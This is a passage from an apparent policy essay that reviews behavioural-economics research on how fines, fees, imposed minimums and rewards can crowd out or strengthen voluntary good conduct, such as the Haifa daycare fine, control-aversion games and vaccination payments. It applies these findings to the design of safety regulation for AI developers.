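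The timing of a payment also matters. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, let participants in an online experiment take money from another person. Some had to pay a fixed fee before taking anything, and others paid a fine of the same size afterwards. The fee reduced the total that people took, while the fine had no significant effect. Under both, people took money less often, but those who did took more. They also thought taking a large amount was more acceptable when there was a penalty.

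Some of that increase could occur without any change in motives, because a participant who wants an equal split has to take more to offset a penalty. Suppose she has 200 points and the other participant has 800. Without a penalty she takes 300, which leaves both with 500. With a penalty of 100 she takes 350, which leaves both with 450. Teixeira allowed for this by comparing rounds in which the taker started with 100 more points, and the increase remained.

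### Weak sanctions and business decisions

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) describes an experiment closer to an AI developer's situation. Participants played managers of manufacturing companies that had agreed to reduce toxic emissions. Keeping the agreement was expensive, and each company would do best if it cheated while the others complied. Some participants faced no sanction for cheating, and others faced a weak one, with a small fine and little chance of an inspection.

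Participants under the weak sanction cooperated less than those under no sanction. They were also more likely to describe the choice as a business decision and less likely to describe it as an ethical one. People who see an ethical decision ask what is right and give little weight to the size of the fine, while people who see a business decision compare the cost of compliance with the expected fine. Under a weak sanction, cheating is cheaper. A stronger sanction raised cooperation again because it made compliance the cheaper option.

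In *Instrument Choice and Motivation*, Goeschl and Perino (2012) looked for the same effect in climate policy. Participants chose between keeping money and having the researchers reduce real carbon emissions on their behalf. A tax on emissions weakened participants' own motivation to reduce them, whereas a compulsory standard did not. This fits Frey's argument from twenty years earlier that prices damage environmental ethics more than standards do.

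Carbon offsets let people pay to have their emissions cancelled elsewhere. Harding and Rapson (2019), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, found that households used 1 to 3 percent more electricity after joining a programme that promised to offset all the resulting emissions. *The Behavioral Response to Voluntary Provision of an Environmental Public Good* (Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh, 2012) reports that households that bought the smallest available amount of green electricity increased their electricity use by 2.5 percent. The extra consumption was too small to cancel the environmental benefit of the purchase.

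These effects are modest and don't necessarily show that anyone's conscience weakened. If an offset cancels the harm from using electricity, households have less reason to use less. The households also chose to pay, and a compulsory charge may feel different.

### A charge as news

The parents in Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation learn something from the fine. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, built a general theory on the same idea. In their model a principal, such as a manager or teacher, wants an agent to work on a task:

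1. The principal learns something that the agent does not know, such as how hard the task is or how good he is at it.
2. She chooses a policy, which could be a reward, a penalty or close supervision.
3. The agent sees the policy, asks himself why she chose it, and decides how hard to work.

In a simple version in Bénabou and Tirole's slides, an agent who makes the effort gains θV at a cost of c, where θ is his ability. The principal gains θW, so she wants him to make the effort.

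Suppose V is 100 and c is 60, and the agent believes that θ is 0.7. He expects 70 from the task, which is more than c, so he works. His manager knows that θ is only 0.4 and worries that he will notice, so she offers him a bonus of 25. He guesses why and lowers his own estimate to 0.4. He now expects 40 from the task and 25 from the bonus, a total of 65, so he keeps working. When the bonus ends, he expects only 40 and stops, so the bonus has left him less motivated than if he had never received it.

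Bénabou and Tirole conclude that this sort of crowding out occurs only if the principal knows something relevant that the agent does not, and is more inclined to use the incentive when that news is bad. If she uses it when the news is good, it crowds motivation in. For example, a heavy fine for mishandling a chemical may motivate workers to take more care by persuading them that the chemical is more dangerous than they had thought.

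An AI developer generally knows more about its own models than a regulator does, so it will learn little from a fee about whether a safety test is worth running. But the regulator knows more about its own resolve. It may also know more about the developer's competitors, so the developer could infer from a new penalty that they have been cheating. Deschamps and Pénin cite experiments by Mulder and colleagues in which sanctions reduced cooperation among people who had trusted each other, apparently because people took the sanctions as a sign that others were cheating.

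### A charge as noise in a reputation

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the charge instead changes what other people can learn from good conduct. Bénabou and Tirole assume that each person chooses an amount of effort, a, to maximise

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

Here v_a is how much the person cares about the cause, v_y is how much she cares about money, and y is the payment for each unit of effort. A fine for falling short has the same effect as a payment, because each unit of effort then saves y. C(a) is the cost of effort. The last two terms represent her reputation, meaning how caring and how greedy observers believe she is, given her effort and the payment. The weights μ_a and μ_y measure how much those beliefs matter to her, and they increase with the number of people who learn of her effort.

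A payment creates doubt about motives because effort then reveals only the sum v_a + v_y·y, whereas without a payment it reveals v_a.

The model has a neat solution if the cost of effort is a²/2 and if caring and greed vary independently, each along a bell curve. Let m_a and m_y be their averages and s_a and s_y their variances. Average effort is then

m_a + y·m_y + (μ_a·s_a − μ_y·y·s_y) / (s_a + y²·s_y)

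The fraction is the part of effort that people make for the sake of their reputation. For a very small payment, the slope of the whole expression is

m_y − μ_y·s_y/s_a

A small charge therefore lowers effort if μ_y·s_y/s_a is larger than m_y. This happens when people hate to look greedy, when they differ more in greed than in kindness, and when the average person cares little about money. As the charge grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero while the direct effect of the money, y·m_y, keeps growing, so a large enough charge always raises effort.

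An example with invented numbers, in which m_y is 0.5 and all the other constants are 1, shows both effects:

| Charge per unit (y) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort from caring and money | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Effort for reputation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total effort | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.30 |

Effort falls by a quarter as the charge rises to 1, and returns to its original level only when the charge reaches about 2.4. A regulator that tried a charge of 0.5, saw effort fall and abandoned the policy would not learn that a charge of 3 raises effort above its original level.

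If nobody can see the effort, μ_a and μ_y are zero and every charge increases effort, although Bénabou and Tirole point out that people may also want to think well of themselves. Once the charge ends, effort is again a clear sign of caring, so it should recover. It did not recover in Haifa, which suggests that the parents had learned something about the centres and were not just worrying less about their reputations.

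### Regulating people who already care

In *Regulating Altruistic Agents*, Heyes and Kapur (2011) compare taxing pollution with limiting it when some polluters already pollute less out of regard for others. Having more altruists makes society better off under a limit but can make it worse off under a tax. They find that a tax is better when nearly everyone is altruistic or nearly everyone is selfish, and that a limit is better in between.

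An industry with one careful developer and one careless one would be somewhere in between. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer a safety floor to a fee for such an industry, even if the fee changes nobody's motives.

### Three kinds of fee for AI developers

None of the people in these studies ran an AI company, so applying the results to AI developers requires inference. Developers seem likely to treat some fees as a price but very unlikely to treat others that way.

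A fee for falling short on safety is the closest match to the Haifa fine. Suppose a law charges a developer $1 million for releasing a model before finishing the required tests, and each week of earlier release earns the company $5 million. A manager who used to ask whether an untested release was acceptable can now ask whether it is worth $1 million, and releasing even one week early earns more than that. The developer also gets less credit for finishing its tests, as in the reputation model.

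Developers are most likely to treat a fee or fine as a price if it is small and fixed and they know that nothing worse will follow. The rules in Asnières-sur-Seine suggest ways to reduce this risk. The fee could rise with the length of the delay and the size of the company, the law could state whom the missing tests put at risk, and the regulator could keep the power to stop a release. The money should probably go to the government, because paying it to the customers who bought the untested model would make it look more like a fair exchange.

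A compute fee that ignores the developer's safety record fits this pattern less well. A company that tests thoroughly and one that barely tests pay the same for a training run of the same size, so paying gives neither an excuse to skip tests. In the reputation model, such a fee is not part of y, and safety work remains as good a sign as before that a developer cares. The exception is safety work that uses a lot of compute. The fee makes that work more expensive, though a developer that does it anyway may look more committed.

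A compute fee could still make developers less restrained about the size of their training runs. A developer that had put off a very large run because of the risks might feel entitled to proceed after paying, particularly if the legislature had presented the fee as compensation for those risks. The households with carbon offsets behaved somewhat like this, but they had reason to believe that their payment cancelled the harm. A compute fee makes a model safer only if the government spends the money on safety. The fee also changes what each developer can afford compared with its competitors, regardless of how people interpret it.

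A flat charge that funds a regulator is the least likely to look like a price. Every developer pays the same amount however much it trains or tests, so it can't pay more for the right to train more or test less. The charge would be a constant in the payoff expression, unaffected by the developer's choice of effort. Managers might still feel that they are paying someone else to worry about safety, but the Haifa study doesn't provide evidence of that.

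However, a flat charge that falls due only when a developer starts a frontier training run resembles the fee in Teixeira's experiment, which people had to pay before they could take any money. That fee deterred some people from taking any, but those who paid it took more. The charge might likewise deter some developers from starting a frontier run, while those that pay might train a bigger model.

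## Rules read as a sign of distrust

A fee lets people pay instead of behaving well. A required minimum does not, but it can offend people who were already doing more than it requires. Economists use the term control aversion for cases where someone who would freely have given more than a minimum gives less once another person imposes it. A developer that had planned two months of testing might do only the three weeks a new law requires, because its managers resent being treated like companies that would have done none.

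### A minimum that costs more than it brings in

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none, and each point the agent gives up is worth two to the principal. Before the agent decides how much to give, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum, which is 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

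A selfish agent gives nothing if he is free and exactly the minimum if he isn't, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. With a minimum of 10, real agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free and 17.5 when she did not, so imposing it reduced her earnings from 46 points to 35. A minimum of 5 also clearly lowered the average. With a minimum of 20, the average was only slightly lower, and the difference could have been chance. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those agents said they saw it as a signal of distrust.

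The size of the minimum matters because many people who dislike control give exactly what they must, so a lower minimum lets them cut back further. This is a harsher reaction than the 20 percent loss of motivation in the simple accounting rule. If the careful developer in that example drops from 100 to the legal minimum, a minimum of 40 leaves the two developers spending 80 in total, compared with 120 under the 20 percent loss. A minimum of 80 still gives 160, but the minimum must now be 65, rather than 50, for total spending to match its level before the law.

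### What later experiments found

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden costs of control* (2025; first appeared in 2012). They largely confirmed that people hold back when someone controls them, but the loss was usually smaller than the principal's gain from the minimum. Kessler and Leider, in *Finding the Cost of Control* (2013), describe an earlier account of this work. In that account, imposing control left principals worse off in only one of three experiments played for money, and only when the minimum was relatively weak.

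People can resent a minimum that still pays off, because it has two effects. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, separate them. The direct effect lifts anyone who would have given less than the minimum. The indirect effect covers every other change in an agent's behaviour, and equals

giving under control − max(minimum, giving when free)

Suppose four agents must each give at least 10. Three would have given nothing and now give 10 each, a direct gain of 30. The fourth would have given 40 and now gives 10, an indirect loss of 30. The total is still 40, but none of it is now voluntary.

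When Schnedler and Vadovic repeated the game at the University of Mannheim with a minimum of 10, about 37 percent of agents gave less when the minimum was imposed, and 18 percent cut their giving by at least 10 points. The indirect effect averaged about −7 points. Kessler and Leider note that in the study's published version, average giving was still slightly higher with the minimum than without it.

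One replication raised the possibility that participants were trying to please the experimenter. According to Kessler and Leider, Hagemann (2007) found that agents who stayed free gave more when the instructions said the principal could "force" them to give than when the wording was neutral. Hagemann also found no significant loss from control, but this is weak evidence because each group had only 30 agents and the gap of 5.3 points was almost the same as the original 5.5.

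Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to the idea. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* describes a field experiment, with data from nearly 3,000 households, that gave little support to the claim that control does harm. The workers returned favours, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

### When people accept a rule

The principal in the original game could have trusted her partner and chose not to. Schnedler and Vadovic suspected that agents would mind a minimum less if she had another reason to impose it. In their model, an agent feels guilty if he gives less than he thinks the principal expects. He maximises

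120 − x − θ·max(0, 2(μ − x))

where x is what he gives, μ is what he believes she expects, and θ is how strongly he feels guilt. Each further point costs him 1 and removes 2θ of guilt, so if θ is above one half he gives exactly μ.

An agent who thinks the principal hopes for 30 points therefore gives 30. If she imposes a minimum of 10 and he concludes that she expects only 10, he gives 10 without feeling guilty. If he thinks she set the minimum for reasons unrelated to him, μ stays at 30 and he still gives 30.

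Schnedler and Vadovic tested two reasons that might have this effect. In one version of the game, the principal had an even chance of facing a computer that always gave as little as possible, and had to decide on the minimum without knowing which partner she had. In another, she started with 20 points that an unrestricted agent could take from her, and the minimum only stopped him from taking. Every outcome was worth the same money as in the original game. The hidden losses were significantly smaller in both versions.

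A minimum safety standard for AI developers has to bind the careful ones too, because a legislature cannot reliably tell in advance which developers are careless. Carelessness also puts the public at risk. Developers may resent a law less if it forbids them to endanger other people than if it demands a contribution to the common good, even when both versions require the same tests.

Kessler and Leider looked for the limits of the effect. Their players met a new partner in each of 20 rounds, and chance decided who would be the agent. Before that, the pair could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 points, which would leave both with 80. The enforceable minimum was only 4. In some versions, players chose the minimum before they knew who would be the agent, so it could bind either of them. In some, it took effect only if both players chose it. Principals lost by imposing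 the minimum only when four conditions held together:

- The pair had a norm of generous giving, which the non-binding agreement created.
- One player imposed the minimum alone, and it bound only the other.
- The minimum was too low to produce much effort by itself.
- The agent did not impose minimums when he was the principal.

When both players agreed to the minimum, or when the pair had no such norm, principals did better with it than without it.

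Frontier developers probably meet the first condition if they have published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and how they respond to any they find. The second is harder to judge. A statute binds every company above its threshold, but if only four or five companies train models that large, each may feel singled out. The legislature controls the third and could avoid it by setting the floor well above a token level. The fourth may hold because AI developers place restrictions on their own customers, such as bans on certain uses, which might make them more tolerant of restrictions on themselves. This effect on their tolerance is a guess, since Kessler and Leider studied individuals.

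### Controlling and informative rules

Self-determination theory, which Deci developed with the psychologist Richard Ryan after the puzzle experiments, offers a broader explanation. According to the theory, people can experience an intervention as controlling or informative. A controlling intervention presses them towards a particular result, so they feel that someone else is directing their actions. An informative one tells them how well they are doing and leaves them feeling capable. Deci's payments for puzzles were controlling, and his praise was informative.

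The theory also distinguishes controlled motivation, which is acting under pressure, from autonomous motivation, which is acting because one endorses the purpose. People can be autonomously motivated without enjoying the task. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, applies the idea to people who feel personally responsible for helping to stop an epidemic, few of whom probably liked wearing a mask. Much safety testing is similar, in that it is repetitive work researchers do because they think it matters.

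On this theory, people should resent a rule less if they helped to write it, because they know the reasons for it and had some choice over its terms. Kessler and Leider's result for minimums that both players chose fits this prediction. But those players had a veto, and a company in a public consultation doesn't have one. A developer that argues against a rule and loses may feel more controlled than one that nobody consulted.

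Companies with real influence may also bargain for a low minimum standard, the kind most likely to do damage. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the required level of safety itself and letting developers propose the tests to show they have met it.

### Enforced rules in a pandemic and for the climate

Research on public mandates covers real rules and uses much larger samples than the laboratory games. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Schmelz surveyed 4,799 people in Germany about five measures, including masks and a contact-tracing app. She asked how much they agreed with following each measure if the government strongly recommended it, and how much if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. They answered on a scale from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree").

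The share of respondents who agreed less under enforcement ranged from 25 percent for travel limits to 40 percent for the app. Between 12 and 28 percent agreed more, depending on the measure, and roughly half gave the same answer to both questions. For masks and travel limits, the increases and decreases in agreement cancelled out.

In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) report an April 2022 survey of 3,306 Germans that covered five climate measures, such as eating less meat and keeping cars out of city centres, as well as COVID-19 measures. Enforcement lowered average agreement, and the drop was 52 percent larger for the climate measures than for the COVID-19 ones.

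| Share of respondents | If voluntary | If enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Contact-tracing app (2020): agree (3 or 4) | 51% | 29% |
| Contact-tracing app (2020): do not agree at all (0) | 22% | 41% |
| Living room at 21°C or less (2022): agree (3 or 4) | 63% | 25% |
| Living room at 21°C or less (2022): do not agree at all (0) | 11% | 43% |

These effects are large, but they concern attitudes. Schmelz and Bowles asked whether people would be comfortable doing something, and they presume that most Germans would say they would obey a mandatory rule even if they disliked it. Lost goodwill matters more for conduct that a government cannot check, and for public support when the government proposes its next rule. The answers about voluntary measures seem to predict behaviour. In the 2020 survey, 36 percent fully agreed to use a voluntary app, and about 37 percent of compatible phones had it within six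 weeks of its launch.

People who described themselves as altruistic were more willing to act voluntarily but also reacted more strongly against enforcement. Enforcement could therefore most discourage the people whose goodwill a regulator most needs. In the 2020 survey, people who trusted the government more showed less control aversion. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* warns that mandates may damage that trust, especially if a government had promised not to impose them. A government that tells AI developers their voluntary commitments will be enough, and then legislates, would run the same risk.

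Belief in a measure's effectiveness made an even bigger difference. Among people convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement raised average agreement. Schmelz and Bowles link this to psychologist Mark Lepper's argument that constraints harm motivation when they seem unnecessary. They acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since a keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban has a reason to believe it would not work.

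Giving respondents reasons had little effect on agreement, whether they read that enforcement would stop others from free-riding or that limiting emissions was a shared moral duty. In Schnedler and Vadovic's games, by contrast, players could see the reason for themselves in the situation. Justifying a rule at the start of a statute may therefore achieve little, while a required test that uncovers a real danger could win over sceptical developers.

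Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up mandates. Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can get a society past a tipping point, "but they come with costs". In the paper's model, people buy an electric car if its cost, minus the value they place on helping the climate, is below the cost of a petrol car. Electric cars become cheaper to own as more people buy them.

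Suppose a petrol car costs 100, an electric car costs 130 and a driver values helping the climate at 20. She buys petrol, because the electric car's net cost to her is 110. A ban on petrol cars in cities then makes them less useful, which raises their effective cost to 125. The ban also annoys her, so she now values helping the climate at only 10. The electric car's net cost is now 120, so she buys it. If wide adoption later brings its price down to 105, the government can lift the ban and she will still choose electric, at a net cost of 95 against 100 for petrol, even if her annoyance never fades. If the ban had reduced the value she places on helping the climate to zero, she would go back to petrol.

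Safety testing could follow the same course if required tests create a market for specialist testers and shared software. Tests would then cost less, and developers might keep running them after a later government repealed the law, even though they cared less about safety than before.

### From people to companies

In a company, founders and senior executives are the closest match to the agents in the laboratory, because they can feel distrusted and they set the safety budget. But they also answer to investors and customers, who have no reason to share their resentment. An executive who cancels useful tests out of irritation with a regulator takes a commercial risk, whereas a laboratory player who gives 10 points instead of 40 makes more money.

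Safety staff are in a different position because they have to ask for resources. When a product team wants to release a model early, a legal requirement gives safety staff an argument that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. They may therefore see a minimum safety standard as support, which would raise their motivation. They are more likely to resent detailed supervision of how they work, particularly if it makes them document tests they consider useless. Some might then stop following up odd results in their own time.

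The effect on total safety depends on who reacts. Suppose 100 researchers on a team each spend a fifth of their time on safety questions they choose themselves. If 37 of them, the proportion who gave less in Mannheim, drop that work and do nothing useful instead, the team loses 7.4 percent of its output. A resentful founder could do more damage with one budget decision.

Managers also influence how staff see a rule, because most staff receive it as an instruction from their employer. If a manager calls a test a formality for the regulator, researchers have little reason to look beyond it. They are more likely to stay interested if the manager explains what the test might find and lets them improve on the required method.

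Licences are more likely than general safety floors to be read as a sign of distrust. A floor applies to every developer above a threshold, but a licensing authority can add conditions or inspections for one company, much as the principal chose whether to restrict one agent. The decision would look less personal if the authority published in advance what triggers an extra condition, such as a failed test or a security breach. A company under closer inspection could then see what caused it and how to end it.

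## Evidence on how often crowding out occurs

Experiments with fines and imposed minimums show that crowding out can happen, but no single experiment can show how common it is. Several teams have pooled many studies, and they disagree partly because they measure different things. Psychologists mostly record what people choose to do after a reward ends. Other researchers record how well people perform while an incentive is in place. Economists often ask whether an incentive achieves as much as it would if it didn't affect people's goodwill. The same payment can therefore look harmful by one measure and useful by another.

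### Rewards, interest and performance

Psychologists have argued for decades over a review of 128 experiments by Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Its main measure, taken from Deci's puzzle experiments, was how long people kept at a task when no reward was offered. Earlier rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. If persistence follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66 percent of the unrewarded group. People's own reports of their interest fell much less, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Praise raised both measures.

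In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reviewed much the same experiments and called the harm to motivation a myth. But they also found that rewards reduced motivation when the task was interesting, people knew about the reward in advance and it depended only loosely on how well they did. They found no such loss when the reward followed performance closely, and rewards made people more willing to continue dull tasks. Safety work includes both dull and interesting tasks. Few researchers enjoy filling in incident forms, so there is little interest for a rule about forms to reduce, but many enjoy the open-ended search for a model's hidden flaws.

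A loss of interest matters to a regulator only if the work suffers. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples, with 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and sport, to measure the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance. The overall correlation was 0.26. It was higher with incentives (0.36) than without (0.27), whereas it would be expected to shrink if incentives made motivation irrelevant. It was lower when the incentive depended directly on performance (0.30) than when the link was indirect (0.45), as with pay for turning up. Cerasoli and colleagues interpret that gap as a form of crowding out.

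The comparison between people with and without incentives is less reliable than the sample size suggests. One study of 110,991 schoolchildren supplies more than half of the people in the review and about 95 percent of those without incentives, so the comparison is partly between employees and pupils. The figure of 0.45 comes from only eight samples. Almost none of the studies changed anyone's motivation experimentally, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it.

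Cerasoli and colleagues combined their figures with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate how much incentives and intrinsic motivation each contribute to performance when both are present. Incentives had a weight of 0.33 for the quantity of work but only 0.06 for its quality, while intrinsic motivation had weights of 0.24 for quantity and 0.35 for quality. A regulator that rewards developers for the number of tests they complete should therefore expect more tests but little improvement in their quality.

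*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), the newest large review of economic experiments, suggests that pay has little effect on performance. It collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour clear results that fit expectations. Measured as a partial correlation, where 0 means that pay made no difference and 1 is the maximum, the corrected effect was about 0.07 in laboratory experiments and close to zero in field experiments, whether people were working, studying or doing something for others.

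A result of zero has several possible explanations. Pay could have raised effort by as much as the loss of goodwill lowered it. The payments could also have been too small or, as Cala and colleagues suggest, could have distracted people from the task. Cala and colleagues measured performance, not motivation, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. They did find that the published economics research was biased toward results in which pay worked. The psychological reviews did not correct for publication bias, so the harm that Deci and his colleagues found may be exaggerated too. Small samples add to the problem. In a survey of 82 related papers that Cala and colleagues cite, the median experiment had 15 people in each condition.

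### Less goodwill, more effort

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. They included every experiment they could find that allowed a test of the standard economic assumption that an incentive leaves goodwill unchanged. The assumption often failed, as crowding out was common and crowding in appeared in 31 percent of the studies.

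Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also sorted the crowding out by its likely cause, and some studies fit more than one. In 49 percent of the 50 studies, the incentive seemed to change how people saw the situation, for instance by making it look like a market. In 29 percent it revealed something unflattering about the person who introduced it, and in 25 percent it offended people's sense of autonomy. In 18 percent, the results pointed to a slower process in which people learn different values. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call these inferences provisional because few of the experimenters had set out to study causes.

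The percentages are not the odds that a law will backfire. The experiments were games about sharing and cooperation, in which people have plenty of goodwill to lose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also count an incentive as crowding out goodwill whenever it achieves less than it would have if goodwill had stayed the same, even if it still improves behaviour.

In an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 192 German students chose how much to contribute to a common project. The payoffs would have led a purely selfish student to give 25 units, but students gave an average of 37. When the experimenters offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, the selfish choice rose to 50 and students gave 53. Total contributions rose by 16 units, but the voluntary part, above the selfish choice, fell from 12 to 3. If an AI law had the same effect, total safety work would rise by more than 40 percent and voluntary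 safety work would fall by three quarters.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes express this in a model. Leaving out a person's own share of the benefits, the motivation to contribute is

s + λ₀·(1 + λ_c + λ_m·s)

where s is the incentive per unit contributed and λ₀ is the person's original goodwill. The constant λ_c is the change that comes from having any incentive at all, however small, and λ_m is the further change for each unit of incentive. Both are negative if the incentive crowds goodwill out. With no incentive, the expression is just λ₀.

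Suppose λ_c is −0.3 and λ_m is zero, so that any incentive removes 30% of a person's goodwill. For a person with goodwill of 10, an incentive of 2 lowers the total to 7 + 2 = 9, while an incentive of 5 raises it to 12. For a person with goodwill of only 2, the incentive of 2 raises the total to 1.4 + 2 = 3.4. The same small incentive therefore makes the careful person less careful and the careless person more careful. Several experiments in the survey also found larger losses among people who had cared more to begin with. This pattern could be acceptable for a weakest-link danger, where safety depends on the least careful developer, but harmful for best-shot research, where the result depends on the strongest single effort.

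In the Irlenbusch and Ruchala experiment, the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 percent of the goodwill, and each further unit of bonus then raised contributions by 0.31 units instead of the 0.42 expected if people were purely selfish. Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them less willing than no payment, and a moderate one made them more willing.

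### Payments for blood and vaccination

Blood donation, the case that started the debate, now has much better evidence than Titmuss could collect. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which offered donors small gifts, and ran a field experiment. The rewards increased the amount of blood collected, and more valuable rewards increased it further. The share of people the Red Cross turned away as unfit to donate did not rise, which is evidence against Titmuss's fear that payment attracts people who hide an illness. However, the study covered gifts to people attending a charity's blood drives, not cash payments to people who sold blood for a living.

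Much of the increase came from donors who switched from other nearby blood drives to the ones offering gifts, so counting only the drives with rewards would have overstated the benefit. In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same three economists randomly offered past donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Donations rose with the value of the card, some donors changed where and when they gave, and the offer had no long-term effect in either direction. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* lists this kind of shift between good deeds as a remaining concern, even where incentives don't reduce motivation. Similarly, a developer that receives credit for testing for one danger may move staff away from testing for another.

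Other blood studies are less encouraging. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, the experiment in which men and women reacted differently, 52 percent of women agreed to a health check to become donors when there was no payment, 30 percent when they would receive about $7, and 53 percent when they could give the money to charity. *Incentivizing blood donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) pooled seven studies and found that financial incentives had no significant effect on donations. These studies leave it unclear how well rewards work, but they give little support to the idea that rewards usually drive donors away.

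Vaccination gives the clearest test, because official records show what people did. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 8,286 people in Sweden, some of whom were offered 200 kronor (about $24) to get a first dose within 30 days. The payment raised the share who did so by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 percent in the comparison group. Messages that appealed to people's concern for others, or asked them to think of arguments for vaccination, had no significant effect.

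Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) looked for delayed harm from paying people to get vaccinated in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. If payment had led people to see vaccination as something to do for money, those offered it should have been less likely to get later, unpaid doses. They were not, and the study was large enough to rule out even a small decline. The offer also did not weaken people's trust, their moral attitudes or their belief that the vaccine was safe. In a second study, the team told Americans about their states' payment programmes and again found no harm.

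Donors to charity also give more when giving costs them less. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) pooled 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers in which a rebate or matching gift lowered the cost of giving. A 1 percent fall in that cost raised total donations by about 1.75 percent, though some publication bias probably inflates the figure.

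All of these are rewards for doing something good, offered to individuals who are free to refuse. Fees, floors and licences are compulsory and cost the developer money. The Swedish vaccination results are consistent with Schmelz's finding that many Germans disliked compulsory measures, because the Swedes could ignore the offer and lose nothing.

### Forests, fisheries and nuclear waste

Research on natural resources is more comparable to regulation, because it often involves outsiders imposing a rule on people who already restrain themselves. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) had groups of eight villagers in rural Colombia decide how much time to spend gathering firewood in a shared forest. More time gathering earned a villager more but damaged everyone's water supply. With no rule, villagers spent less time gathering than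 a selfish player would.

Some groups were then required to keep to the level that was best for the group. In each round, every villager had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected and fined for any excess. Under standard theory, even this weak rule should help, because a selfish player would cut back a little to avoid the fine. The villagers cut back at first, but over the following rounds they drifted towards the selfish choice and ended up no better off than before the rule. Groups that had no rule but could talk between rounds did better.

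A weak penalty does not always crowd out voluntary restraint. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count a similar game, reported by Cardenas in 2004, as a case of crowding in. Villagers took 44 percent less than selfish players would have when there was no penalty, and 55 percent less when there was a small fine for taking too much.

Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas (2008) offer an explanation in *Institutions influence preferences*. They studied games in which villagers could vote on a fine. When a group rejected it, cooperation still rose for a while, perhaps because the vote reminded everyone how they ought to behave. Then somebody took too much, others retaliated by taking more themselves, and cooperation declined. A low fine stopped this decline. On this account, a penalty too small to deter a determined cheat still works if people see it as protection against cheats, but it fails if they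 see it as the price of an extra load of firewood, much as the parents in Haifa seem to have seen their fine as the price of picking up their children late.

Experiments in Colombian fishing communities make it harder to state a general rule. In *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources in the Developing World*, Vélez, Murphy and Stranlund (2010) combined outside regulation with talks among fishers in three regions. The two reinforced each other in only some combinations of region and regulation, and they concluded that a government would have to find this out community by community.

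*Comparing the Effectiveness of Regulation and Pro-Social Emotions to Enhance Cooperation* (López, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) tested penalties and publicity among fishers. In some groups, the experimenters occasionally revealed one fisher's contribution to the rest and explained how much they had lost or gained from it. This raised contributions more than penalties did, even penalties that should in theory have produced the ideal amount. Laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks or report incidents also rely partly on publicity. However, the comparison is limited because the fishers faced neighbours they would meet again, while a developer's peers are its competitors.

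Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found that offering a large payment reduced support for a Swiss nuclear waste store. In 1993 they interviewed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village that the authorities were considering as a site. When asked whether they would accept the store, 50.8 percent said yes. The researchers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, and acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and acceptance was no higher among residents offered more. When the interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind.

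Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that residents had been willing to accept the nuclear waste store as a civic duty, and that offering money removed this reason without being a sufficient reason itself. A generous offer could also have made residents think the store was more dangerous, but the researchers found little sign of this in the interviews. The evidence is weaker because the offer was hypothetical. Residents also heard it minutes after answering the same question without compensation, and some may have wanted to show that money would not sway them.

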